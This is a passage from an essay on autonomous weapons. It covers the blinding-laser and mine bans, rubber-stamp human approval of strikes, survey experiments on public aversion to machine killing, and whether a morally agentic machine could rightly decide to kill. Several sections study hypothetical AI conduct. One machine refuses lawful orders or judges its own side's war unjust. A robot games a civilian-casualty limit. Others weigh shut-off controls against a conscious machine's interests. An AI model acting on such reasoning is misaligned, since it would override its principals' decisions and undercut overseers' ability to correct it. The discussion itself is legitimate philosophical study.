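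But supporters of the ban on blinding lasers also argued that the weapons would cause serious harm. People knew what blindness was like, even though lasers had blinded few soldiers so far. The Red Cross campaigned with photographs of men blinded by gas in the First World War. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI argued that blindness was more disabling than most battlefield injuries and that soldiers could hardly protect themselves against the lasers. It also thought the weapons had limited military value, so states gave up little by banning them.

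The scope of the ban on blinding lasers fits an expressive theory better than a theory based on injury alone. As the ICRC explains, the ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A rangefinder that accidentally blinds an enemy soldier causes the same injury, but the ban doesn't cover it. This limit also has a practical explanation, since armies would never have agreed to give up their rangefinders.

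States banned anti-personnel mines after the weapons had already done harm. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that delegates came to the 1995 conference mainly to tighten the rules on mines, because the existing rules had failed to protect civilians on former battlefields. They agreed to further restrictions in 1996, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines altogether. The treaty's preamble mentions public conscience, but it begins with the hundreds of people whom mines were killing or maiming every week.

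The treaty also helped to make mines disreputable, which supports the claim that law can shape norms, but that effect has limits. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack and had come to think they needed mines, even though mines were still dangerous to civilians.

A ban on autonomous weapons, like the ban on blinding lasers, would come before anyone had measured much of the harm. But if autonomous weapons were better than human soldiers at sparing civilians, the ban would differ from those on lasers and mines. Blinding lasers and mines added to the suffering of war, whereas these weapons would reduce it, and they would be far more useful to armies than blinding lasers. Neither earlier ban shows that objections to what a weapon's use expresses would lead states to give it up even if it was valuable and spared civilians.

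### Approval without attention

If a law required a person to approve every strike, an army could comply by employing officers who approved whatever the software recommended. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Drew Cukor, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, imagined AI pulling the trigger, often with "only passing participation from human beings". Whether such participation expresses respect depends on what the person's approval is meant to show.

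In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, admitted that a machine had been signing his condolence letters to the families of dead soldiers. Some families were insulted, and he promised to sign the letters himself. Signing by hand would not have changed the text of the letters, but it would have shown that he had given each death a moment of his time. The families would have had much the same complaint if they had learned that he signed a stack of them by hand while watching television.

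Small gestures can express respect. Anderson and Pildes point out that courts award nominal damages for violations of constitutional rights, and that a court can acknowledge a wrong with a token payment. But the court has first considered the case and found a violation, whereas an officer who approves a target's name without considering it has acknowledged nothing about the person who will die.

The law might still express respect even if some officers followed it badly, just as a law against torture doesn't start to express contempt when a few guards break it. But the army itself may make careful review impossible, by giving officers 45 seconds for each target and no information of their own. In that case, under the public standard that Anderson and Pildes use, the law's official purpose can't determine what the army's practice expresses. Such a practice may even be worse than openly relying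 on machines, because it encourages citizens to believe that somebody thought about each death.

In a 2018 post, the ICRC similarly said that the intentions of the person who activates a weapon must be closely connected to the specific attack that follows, and that it is not enough for people to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon. An officer who approves every recommendation can also fail to meet this requirement.

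Inspectors couldn't recognise empty approval just by counting how often officers reject a target, because a careful officer working with a very accurate machine would also reject very few. Airports have a similar problem with the staff who watch X-ray screens, since hardly any bags contain a bomb. Some airports insert false images of weapons to see whether the staff notice. An army could add invented targets with obvious faults to the list and cancel them before any attack. An officer who caught them would at least be paying attention, but he might still know too little about the real people on the list to treat their deaths as more than a procedure.

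## Survey experiments on accurate machines and public objection

An Ipsos poll in December 2018 found that 61 per cent of people in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them. The figures come from Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign that paid for the poll. Someone who expects a machine to kill more civilians would give the same answer as someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill. To tell them apart, researchers have to tell respondents that the machine is at least as accurate as a human and see who still objects.

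### A choice between two drones

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report an experiment of this kind with 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot selects the target, or an autonomous drone, whose software selects it. Neither drone endangers his troops, but either might strike civilians mistaken for insurgents.

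One group read nothing about how often this would happen, while the others read figures presented as data from previous operations. The researchers report the 7 per cent in the table, and the other percentages follow from their odds ratios.

| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
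| Slightly higher with the pilot | about 61% |
| Much higher with the pilot | about 66% |

At equal risk, about 87 per cent still wanted the pilot. Participants could first answer "neither" but then had to choose a drone, so even a very weak preference for the pilot counted as much as a strong one. A slight advantage for the machine reversed the majority. A much larger advantage added little further support for the machine, and the last rise in the table could be due to chance.

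About half of these Americans seem to have a small *d*, the value of a human decision measured in civilian deaths. They prefer a human when nothing else is at stake, but not when that puts civilians in even slightly more danger. About a third chose the pilot even when he was much more likely to hit civilians by mistake. They may have done so because they are absolutists or because they didn't believe the figures.

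The scenario's terrorist targets might have made participants more willing to use the machine. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by varying whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The difference had no significant effect. Information about risk changed people's answers in similar ways in all four countries, though support was higher overall in China.

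### Whether respondents believed the figures

Participants may not have accepted that the two drones were equally accurate. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave another 300 Americans the scenario without any figures and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, these participants put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Suppose someone with those estimates reads that the risks are equal and moves only halfway towards believing it. He still thinks the risk is 9 percentage points higher with the autonomous drone, so he chooses the pilot to protect civilians. The experiment would make his instrumental objection look intrinsic.

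The researchers checked whether participants remembered the figures, but not whether they believed them. Still, disbelief probably doesn't explain most of the result. A person who only half believed the figures would need to read that the machine was more than 18 points safer before preferring it. Some people start out assuming a smaller gap between humans and machines, but if half-belief were typical, a slight advantage would not have led a majority to prefer the machine.

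The 300 estimates allow another rough check. For each percentage point by which someone's estimates were more favourable to the autonomous drone, the odds of choosing it rose by about 3.6 per cent, so closing an 18-point gap would multiply the odds by about 1.9. In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0, about what one would expect if people had believed it. The agreement could be luck, because the estimate of 2.0 is imprecise. The effect also lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded participants who had misremembered the figures.

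Some of the 300 respondents concluded on their own that the drones were about equally risky, and they too were more likely to choose the pilot. Since they didn't have to be convinced of the machine's accuracy, their answers are the study's best evidence of an objection that goes beyond targeting errors.

But even they may have expected different results from the two drones, because a drone can kill civilians without mistaking them for insurgents. It could identify an insurgent correctly and fire although his children were beside him. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett ran four experiments with 2,604 participants on how people perceive AI systems that give moral advice. Participants expected these systems to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to harm some people for a greater total benefit, and distrusted advisers of that kind. Someone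 with this expectation could accept every figure in the drone scenario and still predict more civilian deaths. A better experiment would state how many civilians each drone kills in total, then ask participants how many deaths they actually expect.

### The reasons people gave

Most of those who chose the pilot without seeing any figures said that a person would make fewer mistakes. Others objected on principle, and one wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Only 8 of the 216 people in that group mentioned responsibility, and nobody used the word "dignity".

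Responsibility had little influence on participants' choices even when the researchers raised it. Telling some participants that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no more likely than the others to reject the drone.

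The results on dignity are mixed. A month after the main experiment, 836 participants answered three questions meant to measure their concern for dignity. Those who scored higher were more likely to have chosen the pilot, but the difference was not significant in the groups where the pilot was the greater danger to civilians. One question was whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is close to asking about the drones again, so some correlation was to be expected.

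Of the 1,037 respondents, 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity. But 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to, and those who did were more likely to choose the pilot, even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about misidentification. A large minority therefore seems to have an objection that accuracy wouldn't remove, but they don't think of it as a matter of the victim's dignity. Comments such as "Humans have compassion, computers don't" are closer to the arguments about the killer's reasons and the ability to refrain.

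*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that in a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66 per cent of opponents of autonomous weapons said the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction. Some of the 66 per cent may have been objecting to errors rather than on principle, since a person can think that a weapon crosses a moral line because it will kill children by mistake.

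Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, avoid this confusion by asking separately how strong a person's moral conviction is and whether it concerns the weapon's effects or its inherent nature. In two national surveys of Americans, they found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. In an earlier version of the paper (Horowitz and Maxey 2020), they distinguished "moral outcome" types, whose moral concern is about effects, from people with a "moral instinct" against the weapons. Only people with the instinct would be expected to still object if the weapons performed better than humans.

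### Other surveys of the public and the armed forces

Horowitz published the best-known early experiment in 2016. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 61 per cent of Americans supported autonomous weapons that protected American soldiers and were more effective than the alternatives. Support was 41 per cent for weapons used offensively that were no more effective. The political scientist Charli Carpenter complained in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that he had tested only conditions that favoured the weapons and left out others known to change people's minds, such as civilian deaths or malfunctioning robots. Horowitz answered in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that his study was not biased, and that polls without context mix up views about autonomy with views about weapons. A pacifist, for example,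 opposes autonomous weapons because they are weapons.

Both complaints were reasonable, and the later drone experiment largely addresses them. It varies the danger to civilians, and because a drone strike happens either way, a pacifist has no special reason to prefer the pilot.

In 2018 Kevin Young and Carpenter reported that Americans who had watched more science fiction films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films might have taught them to expect malfunctions, or people who already distrusted machines might enjoy such films.

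*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. The survey did not mention accuracy. Respondents in every country gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89). People with principled objections to lethal autonomy rated this system lower, but respondents' views on whether AI is good for society predicted their ratings about four times as strongly. Principled objections were almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together.

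Jungherr and colleagues designed their scale of principled opposition to exclude worries about consequences, but it may not exclude them all. One of its three statements is that autonomous weapons "violate fundamental ethical norms", and someone might agree with it because they expect the weapons to kill civilians.

Soldiers may like the idea of machines doing the fighting less than civilians do, even though they have the most to gain from it. In a 2013 survey of Americans, Carpenter found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, with active-duty troops the most opposed. Good Authority reported that supporters mostly hoped to save American soldiers' lives, but active-duty troops did not share this reasoning. Hardly anyone expected the weapons to reduce war crimes against foreign civilians, the main benefit Arkin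 claims for them.

In a Dutch study by Ilse Verdiesen, soldiers and civilian staff at the defence ministry were more anxious about autonomous drones than human-operated ones, and thought the autonomous drones showed less respect for the dignity of human life. By contrast, 71 per cent of Americans saw no difference in dignity. The Dutch result might reflect professional experience or the different wording of the question. Neither military survey specified how accurate the machine was, so soldiers' opposition could come from knowing how often equipment fails.

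### Moral decisions outside war

Psychologists have found similar reluctance in civilian life. Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies from 2018 on driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. In one, 242 people in the United States and Canada read about a missile aimed at a suspected terrorist in Baghdad, which missed him and killed four children. Half were told that a colonel had decided to fire, and the other half that a computer had. They then rated how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.97 for the colonel and 1.69 for the computer, although the strike had the same outcome in both versions. Other studies in the paper found the same aversion when the decision turned out well.

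This method has an advantage over the drone experiment because participants only have to accept how one story ended, rather than believe a statistic. But one ending doesn't show how often a computer would make mistakes in other cases, so a participant could still reject the computer as the less reliable decision-maker.

The story was also slanted against the computer. Bigman and Gray described it as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the colonel as having a great capacity for it. That can't be the whole explanation, because their study of parole decisions included no such description and found an even larger gap.

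Participants thought the computer was less able to think than the colonel and far less able to feel. Once Bigman and Gray accounted for these beliefs, the difference in acceptability was no longer significant. That fits the view that whoever decides to kill must be able to grasp what a life is worth. But making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not make people more willing to let it decide. People were more accepting when the machine was limited to giving advice, or when it seemed more expert and its advantage over humans was obvious. Because greater expertise weakened the objection, the objection is at least partly about results.

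Later research suggests that people don't object equally to every moral decision a machine makes. Laakasuo and colleagues (2023) found that people accepted a human nurse medicating a patient by force, but not a robot doing so, even when the consequences were identical. They accepted either one disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. If this pattern holds in war, people might object to a machine that decides to fire but not to one that refuses to.

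People can also judge a machine's choice by the same standards as a human's and still doubt that the machine should be choosing. In *AI in the Sky*, participants considered a strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Among those willing to judge a machine morally, more than 80 per cent said the decision-maker should launch the missile, whether it was the pilot, the AI or the autonomous drone, but they differed in how they distributed blame.

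Some of the aversion is unrelated to killing. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes experiments in which people hesitated to let algorithms make decisions that affected a third party, including financially. In other studies, some people preferred a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better. Part of the preference for the pilot at equal risk may therefore be a general distrust of machines. Researchers could measure that part by asking the same participants to choose between a person and an equally accurate machine for a harmless task, such as sorting parcels.

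### Opinion as evidence in the argument

Most arguments for human control don't depend on how many people accept them. If a state's killings need a human author, they need one even in a country where everybody prefers machines. Majority support for a human pilot might only reflect the same distrust people have of algorithms that handle money.

Sparrow's argument from convention assumes that most people understand killing by robot as deeply disrespectful. The American survey results count against that premise. Only 41 per cent of respondents thought killing by the autonomous drone was less ethical, and most saw no difference in dignity. "Disrespectful" and "undignified" don't mean quite the same thing, but if a convention were strong enough to make killing by robot insulting, more respondents should have judged it worse.

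The surveys are also evidence about whether there is a shared public conscience for the Martens Clause to refer to. When the risks are equal or unknown, respondents widely agree that a human should decide, but they agree much less when a human decision would put civilians in greater danger. If public conscience means what people conclude after a serious debate, as Sparrow thinks, a short online questionnaire can't measure it.

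Nearly all of these studies also asked people to imagine themselves on the attacking side. The Americans who chose between the two drones were in no danger from either, and the study did not survey Nigerian villagers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute that asked about both sides. In that survey, 71 per cent of respondents would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, but only 60 per cent would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. Neither question stated how accurate the weapons were. Adding accuracy figures to the question about being attacked, and putting it to people who live near a war, would come much closer to measuring *d*.

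## Whether a machine with moral agency could meet the conditions

According to the intrinsic arguments, a human must make the decision to kill. Most of these arguments rest on human abilities, such as understanding why a killing is justified or answering for it afterwards. A moral agent can understand moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. If a machine became a moral agent, it might be allowed to decide whom to kill under some of these arguments.

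| Reason for human control | What whoever decides must have | Would a machine that was a moral agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing for the right reasons | The ability to act on the facts that justify the killing | Yes |
| Being able to refrain | The ability to see a reason for mercy and hold fire | Yes, unless its makers prevented it |
| Grasping what a life is worth | An understanding of what the victim loses | Yes, if understanding doesn't require feeling |
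| Respect between enemies | The ability to relate to the target as one subject to another | Perhaps only if it was conscious |
| Answerability | The ability to deserve blame, and perhaps punishment | Yes for blame, but philosophers disagree about punishment |
| Public authority | An office that the public has conferred and controls | Only if a state gave it one |
| Shared risk | Something of its own to lose | Only if its destruction would be a loss to it |

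Shared risk is on the list because of an old idea that soldiers may kill one another partly because each of them risks death.

### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted revenge for other robots the enemy had destroyed. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, because a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does. That leaves the machine itself, and Sparrow argues that it could be responsible only under demanding conditions.

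1. Someone is morally responsible only if it makes sense to punish or reward him.
2. Nothing counts as punishing him unless he can suffer.
3. His suffering must matter morally, so that if he turned out to be innocent, we would have done him a serious wrong.
4. So a machine could be responsible only if its suffering mattered as a person's does.

An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow says none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. He doubts that any machine will ever suffer. If machines did, "our machines would have become our soldiers", and sending them to war would no longer avoid risking soldiers' lives.

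Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander doesn't control, but he doesn't understand them well enough to be responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument and the right-reasons argument both rest on an incoherent presupposition. It does seem odd that a machine could really decide to kill someone without anybody being responsible. We blame the adults who armed the child, so his example doesn't show that this is possible.

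*Punishing Robots* answers Sparrow by separating four functions of punishment: deterrence, retribution, rehabilitation and incapacitation. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, rehabilitate it by retraining it, and deter it by threatening its goals. For example, a robot might be ordered to clear a house of armed fighters, with a 90 per cent chance that its mission will count as a failure if any unarmed person dies. It would then kill an unarmed person only if its chance of success would otherwise fall below 10 per cent. Only retribution requires suffering, and the paper gives retribution little weight compared with the lives that autonomous weapons might save.

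The threat in this example stops working after the first death, because the robot would face no further penalty for killing more unarmed people. *Punishing Robots* notes a similar gap in an order to kill no more than three civilians. A robot that reached the last room without killing anyone might throw in grenades if there were three civilians inside. Better orders could close these gaps, but they would only control the robot's behaviour. A robot that spares people to protect its score needn't understand why killing them would be wrong. This reply therefore answers someone who wants punishment for its effects, but it doesn't give the victims' relatives what Sparrow thinks they are owed, which is to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

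In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley goes further and argues that a robot could deserve blame even if it couldn't suffer. He imagines a robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents what it did wrong and how serious it was, and changes how it judges similar actions in future. The robot could acknowledge its fault and tell its critics what it was changing. Cogley accepts that destroying or disabling it might not strictly be punishment, because punishment has to harm someone, but he thinks this could still achieve the defensible aims of punishment. He also thinks the robot would have little or no moral status, since it would feel no pain and have few aims of its own, and that an army could send it into battle in place of soldiers.

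Cogley also describes an experiment in which people played a game that involved finding seven items, judged by a robot called Robovie. Robovie insisted they had found only five, although they had found more than enough to win. Afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot accountable to some degree, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. But the researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, so the players who blamed it were wrong about who had cheated them. This makes people's readiness to blame a robot poor evidence that it deserves blame.

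Whether machine guilt is enough for answerability depends on how criticism affects the robot. A spam filter adjusts when a user corrects it, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. Cogley's robot responds to moral criticism in particular, but if that criticism only changes its settings, blaming the robot is much like repairing it. To be answerable, the robot would have to be able to reject blame and argue that it was right, as a person can. Its commanders could then no longer count on it to accept correction.

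### Whether moral agency requires feeling

The disagreement between Sparrow and Cogley is part of a wider one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes "accommodating" views, on which an AI system could be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough. It also describes sceptical views, on which current systems lack something that moral agency requires, such as consciousness or moral understanding.

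In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that beings that don't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A zombie standing on your foot might step off when you say that it hurts, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to your reason, because it has never felt pain. A killer robot, she writes, cannot become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions.

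Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that feelings are not the only way to recognise moral reasons. A blind person can have the concept of red without having seen it. Similarly, a machine could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and treat this as a reason not to hurt them. Someone who takes a longer way home to avoid injuring a bystander is responding to a moral reason. Semler thinks a machine without feelings could do the same, as long as it would act differently if the reasons were different. On this account, understanding why something is wrong means being able to explain it in one's own words and apply the explanation to new cases.

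The view that understanding a harm requires having felt it fits killing poorly, because nobody who decides to kill has experienced death. Véliz allows that people can sympathise with pains they have never had, such as those of childbirth, so she could say that soldiers learn enough from ordinary fear and loss. But much of what makes death bad isn't a feeling. A man who dies won't see his children grow up, and a machine without feelings could apparently know this and count it as a reason to capture him instead. Semler objects that Purves and his colleagues never explain why a lack of consciousness would prevent a machine from acting for reasons. If Semler is right, a machine that counted such facts as reasons could satisfy the right-reasons argument even without feelings.

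Respect between enemies is harder to explain without consciousness. In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) imagines a sophisticated weapon that tries hard to preserve life and kills only rarely, to protect people. If Heyns would still object to it, Haiden thinks the reason must be that the weapon isn't conscious. Preserving a man's life may be its main goal, but it can't appreciate, as another conscious being can, that he has his own point of view. Haiden draws on the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who holds that people deserve respect because they are conscious.

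Haiden takes the objection to be that a killing by a non-conscious machine violates dignity, and he doubts that it necessarily does. If he has identified the objection correctly, it wouldn't apply to a conscious machine. Heyns wrote that machines "by their very nature" can never understand the importance of life. That assumption excludes conscious machines and needs an argument.

Other tests of agency are easier to pass. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a study in which Frank Martela found that two AI agents seemed to pursue goals, make genuine choices and control their actions. One plays the video game Minecraft, and the other is a fictional killer drone. Martela based his test partly on the work of the philosopher Christian List. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says that a system that passes his own test has free will in a "pragmatic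 and diagnostically useful sense". A drone could have free will in this sense without understanding why it is wrong to kill a prisoner.

### Language models as candidates

Language models can already discuss the reasons for and against a killing at length. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that they arguably respond to reasons to some extent, because they couldn't handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want and why. It asks why, if they can respond to a user's reasons, they couldn't also respond to their own. But it also notes that a model can analyse a situation deeply and remain entirely passive. In a weapon, the model's reasoning would have to control the decision to fire. If a separate program made that decision, even an excellent moral analysis by the model would not affect whether the killing was done for the right reasons.

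In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible. A responsible agent has commitments that it regards as its own. Someone who promises to return a book understands that she has committed herself and can recognise later that she has failed. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake in this sense, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks that a language model's words also have meaning only for others. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word and picks one, often partly at random, and randomness doesn't make the result a choice.

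Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but few people who think models might be agents rely on randomness. He also says that models learn to predict existing text and don't generate their own during training, but they do generate answers in a later stage, when developers adjust them using ratings. Keshet could reply that the ratings come from outside, but so do a soldier's upbringing and military training, and we don't conclude that soldiers have no commitments of their own. A description of the mechanism can't settle whether models have commitments, because a description of neurons firing wouldn't include a person's commitments either.

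A more practical difficulty is that models lack a stable point of view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A weapon that judged a strike excessive when an officer described it one way, and acceptable when he described it another, would hardly have a judgement of its own. An army could test for this by rewording the same case many times. The paper distinguishes moral competence, or how well a system handles morally relevant information, from moral agency, which includes bearing responsibility. Consistent answers would be good evidence of competence, but Véliz and Keshet would still deny that they were evidence of agency.

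### Jenkins and Purves's dilemma

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that intelligent machines raise serious difficulties whether or not they are conscious. If the machines aren't conscious, they may lack capacities that people rely on in moral decisions, such as empathy. If they are conscious, that is less of a worry, but they may have moral standing, and people would be creating them to do what people want. Jenkins and Purves conclude that in either case it will be hard to program machines to make moral decisions reliably.

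As a claim about reliability, the argument is weaker for machines without consciousness. How well they decide is an empirical question, and the better-than-human case largely assumes that they decide well. But the dilemma also applies to the arguments that a human decision has value in itself. A machine that feels nothing may be unable to give its victims the respect they are owed, and a machine that can feel may be owed respect itself.

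If, as Semler and Cogley suggest, a machine could act for moral reasons and deserve blame without being able to suffer, an army could have a responsible decision-maker that it couldn't hurt. Such a machine would satisfy the arguments about reasons and, on Cogley's account, answerability, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who agrees with Haiden that the dignity objection is about consciousness. A machine could therefore meet all the conditions only if it were conscious, and then it might be wrong to make it fight.

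### A weapon that could refuse

Sparks writes that machines capable of moral judgement would have "a kind of freedom", because they could hold themselves to a standard independent of their own motivations and ours. If a commander ordered such a machine to attack a convoy, it might refuse because it expected too many civilians to die. A good soldier should also refuse if the attack would clearly be unlawful. But the machine might also refuse lawful orders, spare a man like the one Orwell spared, or decide that its own side had no right to be fighting.

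If an army trained the machine never to refuse, its willingness to attack would be no evidence that it had judged the attack justified, and the argument about the ability to refrain would apply to it again. If the army left it free to refuse, commanders would lose some of the control that makes machines attractive. Civilians might gain some protection, since a ruler who wanted to massacre protesters would again have to worry about disobedience. But a thousand machines running the same software would probably all refuse or all obey, whereas human soldiers would be more likely to split.

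A machine with moral status could also be wronged by being made to fight. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that shaping an AI system's desires so that it willingly serves people would impair its autonomy, which is a reason not to create it, though other reasons could outweigh it. Armies also try to shape what recruits want, but recruits have lives and values before they enlist, and most can eventually leave. A machine built to want to fight would have no earlier values to compare with the ones its makers gave it.

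*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes two dangers that developers should avoid: creating AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that matter morally. In a weapon, precautions against one danger could cause the other. A remote shut-off that protected civilians from a faulty machine would also let an officer kill that machine, one of his own soldiers, at any time without a trial.

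The losses on each side of the better-than-human case would change as well. Suppose that in killing 1,000 enemy combatants, soldiers would kill 100 civilians and lose 50 of their own, while machines would kill 20 civilians and lose 200 of their own. If the loss of a machine doesn't count as a death, the total, leaving out the enemy combatants, is 20 deaths with machines and 150 with soldiers. If it counts as a fraction *m* of a human death, the total with machines is 20 + 200*m*, which is higher than the total with soldiers once *m* is above 0.65. A machine that engineers could restore from a backup might lose very little when the enemy destroyed it, so *m* could be close to zero even if the machine was conscious.

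We may not know whether *m* is a person. Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, expects that AI systems may soon exist that could be persons or could fall far short of it. Treating them as persons may sacrifice real human interests for nothing if they aren't, but refusing to do so may wrong them terribly if they are. An officer would face this dilemma when deciding whether to risk soldiers' lives to recover a damaged machine, and so would the enemy if the machine tried to surrender. Sparrow asked in 2007 whether intelligent weapons should have rights under the Geneva Conventions. If a machine were a person, it would be hard to justify refusing it those rights, and a treaty that regulated it only as a weapon would leave out what the army owed to it.

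### What could still exclude it

If a conscious machine understood death, could refuse orders and answered for what it did, it would be difficult to defend the view that it may not decide to kill a human being simply because it is not human. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes that a being's body and underlying architecture should affect its moral status only through its psychological and social properties. The proposal concerns how we should treat such beings, but the same reasoning seems to apply to whether they may kill. If a visitor from another planet joined a human army, and feared death and grieved for friends as its comrades did, its biology alone would be a strange reason to say that it wronged the enemies it shot.

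Shared mortality is another possible ground for excluding machines, since a machine with a backup risks little in battle. However, a condition that required real danger would also exclude many human decisions, because the pilot of a remote-controlled drone risks little too. The condition might instead require only that whoever decides can understand what it is to lose everything, which a conscious machine without a backup could meet.

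A soldier who holds his fire to make sure that a stranger is armed risks his own life for that person, which is one of the clearest ways of showing respect in war. A machine that doesn't value its survival, which Arkin counts as an advantage, gives up nothing by waiting. The civilian is safer with the machine, even if the soldier's restraint shows more respect. A machine that did value its survival could make the same sacrifice, but it would also have the soldier's motive for shooting too soon.

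Membership of the political community is the condition most likely to exclude a machine that met all the others. A state could commission the machine as an officer by law, and might not have to make it a citizen first, since the French Foreign Legion and Britain's Gurkha regiments recruit foreigners. Moral agency would help the machine meet Cordelli's conditions by allowing it to act intentionally and for reasons appropriate to its office. But unlike an ordinary weapon, a machine with its own values might put them before the public's, as a mercenary might.

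Citizens could also insist that fellow citizens carry the burden of killing in their name. This reason would count against foreign soldiers as well as machines, so it doesn't depend on species. It would exclude machines only until the public admitted them as members, with whatever rights and duties that involved. The subtitle of *Against Coercion* describes AI alignment as a "synthetic social contract", and some kind of contract would probably be necessary, because a machine that had no rights and couldn't vote or resign would be more like a slave sent to war than a public official.

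A law could reasonably require a human being to make the decision even if moral agency is what matters. International law forbids armies to recruit children under fifteen, regardless of whether a particular fourteen-year-old is mature enough to understand what he is doing. The age limit is easy to check, and mistakes about maturity would be terrible. Philosophers don't agree on what would make a machine a moral agent, so no inspector could test for it, and a state that wanted to avoid blame would have a strong reason to claim that its weapons qualified.
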